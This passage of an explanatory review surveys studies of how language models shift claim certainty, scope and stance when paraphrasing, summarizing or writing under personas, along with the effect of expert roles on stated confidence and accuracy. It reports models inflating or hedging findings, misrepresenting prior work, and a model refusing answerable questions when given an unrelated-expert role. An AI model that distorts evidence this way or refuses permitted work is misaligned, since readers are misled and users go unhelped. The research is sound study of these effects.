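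| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them. It changed about as many findings in total as GPT-5.4 nano, but in a different direction. In the Claude family, the larger models changed fewer findings in total, almost entirely because they strengthened fewer. They weakened about as many as the small model did.

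GPT-5.4 also strengthens some claims. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, it made 16.2% of them more certain and only 2.8% less certain. A weakened finding isn't necessarily an understatement, because the authors may have overstated their result.

Another worry is that a GPT model was judging other GPT models, so Belem and colleagues also scored the news rewrites with a classifier trained on the certainty labels from Wührl and colleagues. By its scores, all five main models strengthened findings more often than they weakened them, and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite. Both results agree with the GPT judge's. Because the classifier barely registers stronger wording, the agreement is fairly convincing for the five main models but is weaker evidence for GPT-5.4 mini.

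### Repeated rewriting and whole abstracts

People often put a text through a model more than once. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first paraphrase.

In X-ray sentences, the added certainty accumulated over repeated passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one pass and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. One report said that there "could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present", and finally they "are present". Each step looks small, but the last version states a diagnosis that the radiologist didn't make.

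A persona experiment should therefore have the model revise the neutral text as many times as the persona's text. If a model drafts an abstract and then revises it as an enthusiast, researchers should compare the result with a draft that the model has revised with a neutral prompt.

Users more often give models whole texts than single sentences. Belem and colleagues had the five models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarize each in one sentence. Of the claims the judge could match between source and output, 15.0% to 24.8% changed in certainty. Increases were 3.1 times as common as decreases for GPT-5.4 nano and 11.3 times as common for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the two models that had raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single findings now raised it more often than they lowered it.

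The overall rates were lower, at 2.0% to 5.0%, for 800 full findings sections from X-ray reports. This doesn't mean that longer texts are safer, because the unit of counting is different and claims that the model left out aren't counted.

Abstracts of machine learning papers contain fewer hedges since language models came into wide use. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from such papers, reports that common hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words before that point to 1.45 after it. Models that remove hedges could have caused this, but so could a change in fashion or in the kind of work that researchers submit.

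### Scope in summaries

A summary can keep a finding's original certainty and still apply the finding to too many people. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without assigning the models a role. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full articles about clinical studies.

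Two experts coded each text as having a broad or a restricted conclusion. A conclusion counted as broad if it did at least one of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it had a broad conclusion and the source had only restricted ones. The reverse counted as an undergeneralization. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, independently coded 100 of the texts and agreed closely with the experts (0.79 to 0.95 out of 1).

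In one case, an abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the study period, and added a general claim of safety.

For the newer models, Peters and Chin-Yee report rates of overgeneralization and undergeneralization as percentages of 100 medical abstracts. Undergeneralization looks negligible on that basis, at 2% to 5% with a simple request for a summary. But only 20 of the 100 abstracts had a broad conclusion that a model could narrow, and the other 80 had one that it could broaden. Dividing by the number of opportunities gives a fairer comparison:

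| Model, with a simple request | Restricted conclusions made broad (of 80) | Broad conclusions made restricted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

Llama 3.3 70B and ChatGPT-4o still tend strongly to broaden conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as likely to narrow a broad conclusion as to broaden a restricted one, although 20 abstracts are too few for a precise estimate. For Claude 2, a similar calculation on all 200 abstracts gives 11% broadened and 12% narrowed.

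Newer models often did worse. On the medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo produced 30 more broad conclusions than the abstracts contained, and ChatGPT-4o produced 45 more. The excess was 31 for Llama 2 and 69 for Llama 3.3. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with an excess of 21. Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, so these numbers are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

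Some of the changes they counted are only stylistic. For example, DeepSeek changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a summary of a study of weight-loss surgery, and many scientists would accept either for a well-run study. The coders compared each summary with its source but didn't judge which conclusions the results supported. The rates therefore measure departures from the source, and the share of summaries that misreport a result is probably smaller.

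Peters and Chin-Yee also note that the broader claims often included hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore widen a finding's scope while lowering its certainty, and a judge that scores only certainty could rate the summary as more cautious than the source.

The comparison with human writers is better controlled than the one for news, because the models and the people summarized the same articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized 100 articles that NEJM Journal Watch, a digest written by medical experts for other experts, had also covered. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the digest's (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). The odds for the digest's summaries didn't differ significantly from those for the original articles.

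Those experts are a demanding standard. University press officers, who overstated a third of the correlational findings in Sumner and colleagues' sample, might have generalized at a rate closer to the models'. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a model given the role of a domain expert or a press officer might also generalize at a different rate, but they didn't test this.

### Stance in essays

A model can also change which side a writer takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini, and about half of those relied on it heavily. A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

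The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people without a model. The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that the model weakened people's positions. It also concerns opinions, and no set of results can determine how strong an opinion should be.

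Abdulhai and colleagues also studied editing, which is closer to what researchers ask models to do. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks didn't outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". When asked only to correct the grammar, the Claude model deleted "perhaps" and changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison.

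That example is striking, but the team didn't count how often edits changed a conclusion. They measured changes in vocabulary, emotional language and overall meaning, and found that all three changed more than in the students' own revisions. An essay can change a lot on these measures and still defend the same position with the same confidence.

### Requests that make models hedge

Newer evidence shows that models weaken claims, at least when the prompt asks for text that can withstand criticism. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. No prompt assigned a persona. When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used.

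The result changed when the prompt called for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra then softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%, describing them as false or unproven. GPT-4o softened 15%, Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro softened 8%, and these three retracted almost none. Asking for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers had much of the same effect on GPT-6 Astra.

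Softer claims may be more accurate, since authors overstate things. Two PhD students therefore checked GPT-6 Astra's treatment of 58 claims against the full papers. Liao and colleagues used rewrites from an even stronger prompt, which asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students found 28 of the changes justified and 10 unnecessary. Every change to a claim that both considered overstated or contradicted was justified. All four changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary, so those four are understatements in the strict sense.

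The extra qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The two students examined 60 of them, most written by GPT-6 Astra, and both called 36 redundant and 3 wrong. Redundant caution may still affect readers. Four other PhD students rated how certain the authors seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.35 for polished paragraphs and 3.38 for those that addressed a reviewer's concerns. The size of that gap is very uncertain because there were only four readers.

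In persona experiments, the apparent effect of a persona depends heavily on the wording of the neutral prompt. If that prompt mentions peer review, a model like GPT-6 Astra may already hedge so heavily that a cautious statistician persona seems to add nothing. The same persona could appear to have a large effect if the neutral prompt asks for polishing instead.

Overstatement and understatement can also occur in the same answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. The systems could search only earlier work. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%.

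Answers written without a persona mostly described a question as open but presented earlier papers as having nearly answered it. Exaggerating earlier work in this way makes new work look less original than it is. Of 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

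## Thirty author personas writing up the same papers

To test the effect of author personas directly, Qiu and colleagues had a language model write up the same results from each of a set of machine learning papers under 30 personas. A model judge then decided which versions made the stronger claims. The differences between personas were large. The researchers estimated that the judge would rate an abstract by an assistant professor persona bolder than one by a postdoc persona about 93 times in 100.

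The prompts told each persona what tone to take as well as who to be. The experiment shows that a prompt can make an abstract much more or less assertive, but not how often the assertive version is wrong, because the judge never saw the results.

### From a paper to a verdict

The papers were 8,485 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. The procedure had four steps:

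1. GPT-4o-mini extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper and dropped the narrative and the references.
2. A language model wrote an abstract from this material under each persona. (Qiu and colleagues name the models that did the extracting and judging, but not the one that did the writing.)
3. GPT-4o read two abstracts of the same paper and picked the one with the stronger claims.
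4. A statistical model converted these verdicts into a score for each persona.

Ten of the personas are jobs or career stages, such as a postdoc or an industry researcher, and the other 20 are named scientists. Every persona prompt told the model it was a co-author and described a tone. A second instruction, the same for all 30, asked for an abstract in academic style that was "not too promotional" and within 15 words of the original's length.

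To place the personas on a scale, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of them on 20 papers. Thirty personas form 435 pairs, so there were 8,700 comparisons, or one verdict per pair of abstracts. GPT-4o therefore didn't reread each pair in reverse order, unlike Belem and colleagues' judge. If the order was random, any effect it had on the verdicts would only add noise.

### From verdicts to scores

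The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. Each persona has a strength π, and the probability that persona A's abstract beats persona B's is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Qiu and colleagues chose the persona strengths, π, that made the 8,700 verdicts most probable. A persona's rhetorical score is log π, which places it on a scale of assertiveness.

The assistant professor scored 0.588 and the postdoc −2.071. Undoing the logarithm gives strengths of 1.80 and 0.126, so the assistant professor should win 1.80 / (1.80 + 0.126), or about 93%, of their comparisons. The industry researcher scored 1.531, which gives a strength of 4.62, and should win 4.62 / (4.62 + 1.80), or about 72%, of comparisons with the assistant professor.

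Here are all ten occupational personas, with the last column calculated in the same way:

| Persona | Tone the prompt asked for | Score | Chance of beating the assistant professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researcher | Driven by metrics, practical impact, little speculation | 1.531 | 72% |
| PhD student on a deadline | Rushed, complete rather than persuasive | 0.976 | 60% |
| Mathematical theorist | Abstract, no claims of real-world relevance | 0.721 | 53% |
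| Assistant professor | Technical, cautiously optimistic | 0.588 | – |
| Methods-obsessed researcher | Procedural detail, no broader impact | −0.029 | 35% |
| Junior faculty at a teaching university | Modest, focused on incremental contributions | −0.346 | 28% |
| Senior statistician | Conservative, no broad claims | −1.840 | 8% |
| Postdoc | Overly cautious, no bold claims | −2.071 | 7% |
| Detail-obsessed graduate student | Full of qualifiers and limitations | −3.196 | 2% |
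| Mid-career academic | Overly careful, braced for reviewers' objections | −3.933 | 1% |

The mid-career academic has the lowest score of all 30 personas. Its score implies it would win fewer than one in 200 comparisons against the industry researcher. Each pair had only 20 direct comparisons, so that estimate depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry model being right.

The highest score, 3.106, came from a prompt that names a well-known scientist and also asks for an optimistic tone and an emphasis on how the work contributes to society. Scores for named scientists describe what a model wrote and are not evidence of how those people write.

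The scores are also easy to overinterpret in three other ways.

The 30 scores add up to almost exactly zero, so a score of zero is the average of this panel, not a neutral point. Every prompt in the panel had a persona, so the experiment can measure differences between personas but not the effect of using a persona compared with using none.

A large gap in scores may also reflect a small difference in wording, because the score measures how reliably the judge can tell which abstract is bolder. The judge couldn't call a tie. If one persona always wrote "shows" where another wrote "suggests", and the judge noticed every time, the first persona would win every comparison and the gap would be very large. Certainty distortion has a similar weakness.

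Finally, the scale combines several dimensions of claim strength, mostly scope and importance. Qiu and colleagues define a stronger style as one that expands a paper's implications by generalizing its applicability and emphasizing its novelty, its impact and the difficulty of the problem. A persona could raise its score by adding a sentence about why the problem matters, while wording every finding exactly as a more modest persona would.

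### How far the scale can be trusted

Qiu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments against those of 42 people with degrees in computer science. The participants followed the same instructions as GPT-4o and made 420 judgments on 69 pairs of abstracts, about six per pair. Of these pairs, 45 compared two personas and 24 compared a persona with the paper's real authors.

The human majority agreed with GPT-4o on 61 of the 69 pairs (88.4%), compared with about 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 94%, but even the low end is good for a judgment this subjective. The agreement rate also depends on how different the personas in each pair were, since almost anyone could tell the industry researcher from the mid-career academic. Scores calculated from the human majorities ranked the texts in nearly the same order as GPT-4o's scores (a correlation of 0.92).

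The second check was whether the choice of personas mattered. Qiu and colleagues split the panel at random into two sets of 15, scored the papers' original abstracts separately with each set, and repeated this 1,000 times. The two sets' rankings of the papers had an average correlation of 0.89. Picking a different 15 personas from the same list would therefore have produced much the same ranking.

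Both checks support the scale as a measure of how assertive an abstract sounds, but they don't test whether the abstract's claims are true. The human judges didn't see the results either. GPT-4o judged both sets of personas, so any bias it has would affect both rankings alike.

### Bolder than the original authors

Two-thirds of the personas wrote more assertively than the papers' own authors did in their abstracts, even though the prompt had told every persona not to be too promotional. Qiu and colleagues also found restrained personas much harder to create than bold ones, and they conclude that language models have an intrinsic tendency towards stronger rhetoric.

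The results for the occupational personas partly support this. The original abstracts average about −1.0 for 2017 to 2023 and −0.6 for 2024 and 2025, calculated from the group scores in the paper's tables. Six of the ten occupational personas score above both figures, including the junior faculty member, whose prompt asked for modesty, and the methods-obsessed researcher, whose prompt ruled out any discussion of broader impact. Only the four personas whose prompts asked outright for caution, conservatism, qualifiers or caveats score below the human authors. Mild requests for restraint didn't lower the model's scores to the human average.

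The two-thirds figure depends partly on the choice of personas. Qiu and colleagues picked them by hand to cover a wide range of styles, and a list with more statisticians would have produced a lower fraction. The comparison with human authors is also less fair than the comparison between personas. The model worked from the same extracted methods and results for every persona, so it couldn't mention weaknesses discussed only in a paper's limitations section, whereas the human authors knew the whole paper.

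The tendency may not hold for newer models either. Liao and colleagues ran a similar task without personas, in which 12 models wrote paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results. The prompt named a top conference but didn't mention peer review. In discussion paragraphs, GPT-4o added qualifications that the sheet didn't support at a rate of only 0.04 per 100 words. GPT-6 Astra added 0.98 per 100 words, with at least one in every discussion paragraph. It might be easy to get a cautious persona from GPT-6 Astra but hard to get a plain statement. Nobody seems to have rerun the 30 personas on a model like that.

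### The role and the tone

The prompts set a tone as well as a job title, so the table can't be read as a ranking of professions in which industry researchers exaggerate and statisticians hold back. The postdoc's prompt specified an "overly cautious" tone and no bold claims, while the assistant professor's specified cautious optimism. Those instructions should produce a gap between their abstracts, whatever the job titles contribute.

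Some of the scores suggest that tone accounted for most of the personas' effect. A senior statistician trained in classical methods and a postdoc starting independent research are quite different characters, but both prompts included instructions to be cautious and avoid broad or bold claims, and the two scores are only 0.23 apart. By the model's estimate, the statistician's abstract would beat the postdoc's 56% of the time, which is close to even odds.

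The mid-career academic may owe its very low score to the instruction in its prompt to anticipate "reviewer pushback". Liao and colleagues tested different wordings of a revision request and found that asking the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect. It was also the only mention of review that made GPT-4o add unsupported qualifications. With the same instruction, a sleep-deprived PhD student persona might have scored just as low.

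Tone doesn't explain all the differences between personas. The mathematical theorist's prompt ruled out claims about real-world relevance, which should limit both scope and importance, but this persona scored slightly above the cautiously optimistic assistant professor. The judge may have mistaken dense, abstract statements for sweeping ones, or the model may associate theorists with grand results. Separating the effects of role and tone would require an experiment that pairs each role with each tone.

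This experiment gives no reason to expect that "You are a senior statistician" alone would have the same effect as the full prompt. Which part of the prompt is responsible therefore matters to anyone who uses only a job title, though it may not matter to developers who just want a more restrained abstract.

### What the judge could not see

The judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to say which abstract was "more overclaiming". It saw only the two abstracts, without the methods or results, so it could compare how strong the claims sounded but couldn't check whether the evidence supported them.

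Suppose that, in the walking study, one persona writes that walkers had lower blood pressure than drivers, and another writes that it is unclear whether the groups differ. The first claim is accurate and the second understates the finding. The judge should still pick the first as the stronger claim, and if this happened in every comparison, the accurate persona would get a high score for "overclaiming".

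The same could be true of the real personas. An assistant professor who beats a postdoc 93% of the time may be exaggerating, or the postdoc may be playing down solid results. Both may also be staying within what the results support and differ only in style.

Qiu and colleagues' direct rating of overclaiming, from 1 to 10, did take the results into account, so it comes much closer to measuring whether a paper misreports its findings. They treat it as a weaker baseline because most of the ratings were 2 or 3 and didn't consistently predict how much attention papers received.

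Neither objection is very convincing. If most abstracts describe their results fairly, most ratings should be low. And a good measure of exaggeration needn't predict attention, since readers might ignore exaggerated papers or even punish them. In the paper's regressions, each additional point of rated overclaiming was associated with about 26 fewer citations, although the estimate is imprecise (standard error 13).

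A better objection is that Qiu and colleagues validated only the pairwise judge against people, not the direct ratings. Those ratings may be unreliable. Liao and colleagues had a different model label claims as supported or overstated, based on a sheet of each paper's results. Two PhD students then labeled 40 of the same claims. They agreed with 9 of the model's 12 "supported" labels but none of its 12 "overstated" labels, so the model couldn't reliably identify overstatements even with the results available.

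The paper reports direct ratings only for the original abstracts. For studying claim strength, the most useful addition would have been ratings of the persona abstracts, especially from a tool like James and colleagues', which retrieves the evidence for each claim before scoring it. Without such ratings, we don't know what share of the industry researcher's abstracts claimed more than the results supported, or what share of the mid-career academic's claimed less.

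### The rise in bold abstracts after 2023

Qiu and colleagues also used the personas to score real papers. They compared each of the 8,485 original abstracts with the 30 persona versions of the same paper, which took another 254,550 verdicts. Since every abstract is compared with the same 30 personas, its score depends only on how many comparisons it wins. An abstract that won or lost all 30 would otherwise get an infinite score, so the method pulls each estimate towards a typical value.

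This score accounts for the strength of a paper's results, which a count of bold words does not. The personas wrote from the same results, so the authors score highly only if their claims are bolder than the personas'.

Average scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023, which fits the spread of language models. Authors submitted their papers for ICLR 2023 in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so the 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used it.

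The rise is statistically clear but modest. It is about 0.4 points on the averages given above, less than half the gap between the industry researcher and the assistant professor. If a typical abstract from 2024 or 2025 and a typical earlier one described the same results, the judge would pick the newer one as bolder about 60% of the time.

Hedges in *SciZoom*'s ICLR abstracts fell by 20.7% after ChatGPT's release. Assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level across the dataset's four conferences, which suggests that authors became bolder mainly by hedging less. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) compared engineering abstracts from 256 journals with the trend up to 2022. Words that soften a claim were 13% less common than the trend predicted, and emphatic words such as "clearly" were 20% more common.

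It is harder to tell whether language models caused the rise. Qiu and colleagues sorted the 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 by rhetorical score into ten equal groups and estimated how much of each group's text a model had modified. The estimates ranged from 9.0% in the least assertive group to 20.9% in the most assertive. Across the ten groups, the correlation between average score and estimated model use was 0.904.

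The estimates come from a method described by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. It compares word frequencies in a large batch of text with those in human writing from before ChatGPT and in model-modified text. In tests with a known share of modified text, its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. It works only on batches, so it can't show whether a particular bold abstract involved a model.

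Qiu and colleagues give fairly good evidence that the method doesn't mistake bold writing for a model's writing. Among abstracts from 2017 to 2023, estimated model use stayed below 1% in every group, including the boldest. Among the persona abstracts, all written by a model, a persona's score had almost no correlation with its estimated model use (0.04).

The correlation is therefore probably real, but it is less impressive than 0.904 sounds. Averaging 200 papers at a time removes most of the variation between individual papers, and the resulting averages often correlate strongly. A high correlation also shows only that ten points lie close to a line, not how much of the rise model use can explain.

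The paper's tables allow a rough estimate of that, assuming that the estimated shares are correct, that the earlier groups are also of equal size, and that modified and unmodified text is equally bold within each group. On those assumptions, the text from 2024 and 2025 that no model had modified averages −0.63. All the text from those years averages −0.56, and the earlier abstracts average −0.97. Leaving out the modified text therefore removes only 0.07 of the 0.41-point rise, or a little under a fifth.

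The true share may be higher, because the method misses some model-written text. Models wrote all of the persona abstracts, but the method's estimates for them averaged 57%. If it missed as much in the real papers, model use would account for a little over a third of the rise. Light editing that the method can't detect would add to that, as would authors who have picked up the style of language models without using one.

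Other causes could contribute. Liang and colleagues found higher model use among first authors who post many preprints and in crowded research areas. Competition might lead these authors to make bolder claims whether or not they use a model. The mix of topics also matters, since applied fields such as computer vision had higher rhetorical scores than theoretical ones.

Qiu and colleagues write that the adoption of language models "largely" drove the increase, which is stronger than this evidence supports. An earlier version of their abstract, published as *Measuring Rhetorical Style in Scientific Writing with LLM Personas*, covers the same 8,485 submissions but is more careful. It describes the rise as "aligning with" the growing use of these tools, which implies correlation rather than cause.

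Other data do suggest that models are part of the explanation. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports that hedging began to fall around 2024, mostly in abstracts that a classification procedure had flagged as probably influenced by a model. It fell less in the other abstracts.

### Bold abstracts and citations

Papers with bolder abstracts also got more attention. Each additional point of rhetorical score was associated with about 25 more citations (standard error 6.4), three more posts in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. For comparison, an additional point in the average reviewer score was associated with about 89 more citations. Bold abstracts don't seem to have swayed the reviewers, whose scores had almost no correlation with boldness (−0.015). Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers assess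 the whole paper, while many other readers look only at the abstract.

The data can't establish whether switching between the industry researcher and assistant professor personas, which are about one point apart, would bring a paper another 25 citations. The 25-citation figure comes from comparing different papers by different people, and nobody published the persona abstracts. The analysis accounts for reviewer scores, subfield and year, but not for how famous the authors were or how hard they promoted their work. A well-known laboratory may write boldly and attract citations for unrelated reasons. A few papers with thousands of citations could also strongly influence an average measured in raw citations.

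Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) found a link in the same direction in a much larger study, *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*. They counted promotional words such as "unprecedented" in 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. After adjustment for factors including the journal, the year and the number of authors, an extra percentage point of such words, or about two words per abstract, predicted 9% more citations a year. Their method was better suited to skewed citation counts, but they measured only the words, so papers with truly unprecedented results could account for part of the link. Qiu and colleagues' design handles that problem better. Neither study randomly assigned bold and modest abstracts to papers, so neither can show whether the boldness itself attracts citations.

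## How expert and other roles change stated confidence and detail

The 30 author personas wrote from fixed results and kept close to a fixed length. Most roles that people give a model come without those limits. When a user asks for an answer "as a cardiologist" or "as a data scientist", the model may report more confidence than its accuracy warrants or add details that the prompt doesn't support. The evidence for both effects comes from exam questions and open-ended tasks, so it shows how a role can lead to overstatement but not how often that happens in a results section.

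### Confidence that follows the role

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The expert questions came from GPQA, a much harder set written by people who have or are pursuing PhDs. The models answered first with no role, then as an expert in the subject, a layperson and a randomly chosen person.

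Xu and colleagues used separate prompts for answers and confidence because models that give both together tend to report high confidence however hard the questions are. In one prompt, they gave the model ten questions and asked only for the letters of the right options. In another, they gave it the questions and asked for an estimate, from 0 to 10, of how many answers would be right. On GPQA chemistry, GPT-4o estimated that it would get 69.4% right and got 38.9% when it did both at once. With separate prompts, it estimated 51.1% and got 37.8%, so its overconfidence fell from 30.5 to 13.3 percentage points.

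The method can also overcorrect. On 100 short factual questions from another benchmark, SimpleQA, separate estimates lowered GPT-4o's average confidence from 87% to 25%, which is below the 36% of questions it answered correctly. Stated confidence is evidently easy to change even without a role.

To measure what a role adds, the team calculated an overplacement score. With C for the estimated percentage of right answers and A for the actual percentage:

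overplacement = (C_role − A_role) − (C_self − A_self)

Overconfidence is the accuracy a model predicts for itself minus its actual accuracy, and the score is its overconfidence with a role minus its overconfidence without one. In an invented example, a model with no role predicts 70% accuracy and achieves 60%, so its overconfidence is 10 points. As an expert, it predicts 90% and achieves 61%, for a score of 29 − 10 = 19. As a layperson, it predicts 40% and achieves 59%, for a score of −19 − 10 = −29. When a role barely changes accuracy, as here, the score almost entirely reflects the change in confidence.

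All three models had clearly positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layperson. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o also had negative scores for the randomly chosen person, while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates for that role were fairly balanced. Accuracy varied little between roles.

Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas easily inflate a model's confidence, but their prompts support only the weaker conclusion that models expect experts to score higher than laypeople. The prompt for answers gave the model a role, beginning "You are a", but the prompt for confidence described someone called A, an expert or a layperson in the subject, and asked how many questions A would get right. Predicting a higher score for the expert is sensible if A is a person, since PhDs in the relevant field score 65% on the hardest part of GPQA and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. The prediction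 is wrong only if it is meant to describe how the model itself performs in the role.

The team's demographic experiment doesn't have this problem, because it assigned a race, gender and age group and then asked how many questions "you" can answer. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores in every group. They were less confident as women than as men or non-binary people, and less confident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. Their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's confidence stayed close to its accuracy for all groups. (The paper describes Asian personas as more confident than others in its introduction and as less confident in its conclusion, so it is best to set the findings on race aside.)

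There is therefore good evidence that a role changed two of the three models' statements about their own ability, but weaker evidence that an expert role specifically made them overconfident. All three came out between February and May 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why stated confidence can change without a change in accuracy. Models have a fairly reliable internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that signal and their stated confidence lie along almost unrelated directions in their internal activity (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means no overlap). A prompt could therefore change one without changing the other, though the study didn't test personas.

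### Expert roles and accuracy

An expert's higher confidence would be justified if the role also made the model more accurate. Newer studies mostly find that it doesn't.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 198 questions from GPQA and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. On GPQA, no expert persona reliably improved any model. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas did not significantly improve five of the six models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about 9 points with an engineering expert persona.

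The baseline prompt already gave the model something of a role by describing it as "a very intelligent assistant", so the study shows that "world-class expert" adds little to that description.

Roles that imply ignorance had more effect. o4-mini did worse on GPQA as a layperson, a young child or a toddler than at baseline. Lower confidence in the layperson role may therefore be partly justified for some models. But the pattern isn't consistent, since the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 10 points.

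A role can also stop a model from answering. When Basil and colleagues assigned Gemini 2.5 Flash the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. The role did not change the model's underlying knowledge, so these refusals are an extreme form of understatement.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of expert roles. It tests nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, and in most of those tasks it made no significant difference. Across all models and tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage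 points with each step up in a persona's level of education and 0.8 points with each step up in specialization.

Irrelevant persona details sometimes affected performance more than expertise did. The worst name or favorite color in a set could lower a model's score on a task by almost 30 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may lead users to overestimate a model's reliability, which such details can reduce.

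Expert roles can clearly reduce the accuracy of small models. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters an expert persona matched to each subject in MMLU. All five lost accuracy, from 1.4 points for Mistral-7B to 22.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's drop probably exaggerates how much knowledge it lost. Its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers may have been in a form the scoring didn't recognize.

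The results for these small models and the larger ones give no reason to trust an answer more because the model wrote it as an expert. Readers may still trust it more if the role makes the wording more confident. In experiments described in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people had much less confidence in an answer when its explanation included "I am not sure" than when it sounded certain. Trusting a hedged answer less is reasonable, but it misleads people when the hedge depends on the role rather than the evidence.

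### Medical roles in different clinical settings

An average across tasks can hide large effects that cancel out. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues tested five medical language models in *The Persona Paradox* (2026): MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1. The models read patients' details and chose whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The cases included 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain) and 201 routine cases.

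Each prompt assigned the role of emergency physician or emergency nurse in a single sentence, with no instruction about tone. The roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases, but often lowered it, by about 10 points, in the routine cases.

The medical roles made models choose emergency care more often, by as much as 21 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1. This could explain much of both results, because choosing emergency care more often helps when most patients need it and hurts when most don't. If so, the roles mainly made the models readier to call a case urgent, and whether that overstated the urgency depended on the patients.

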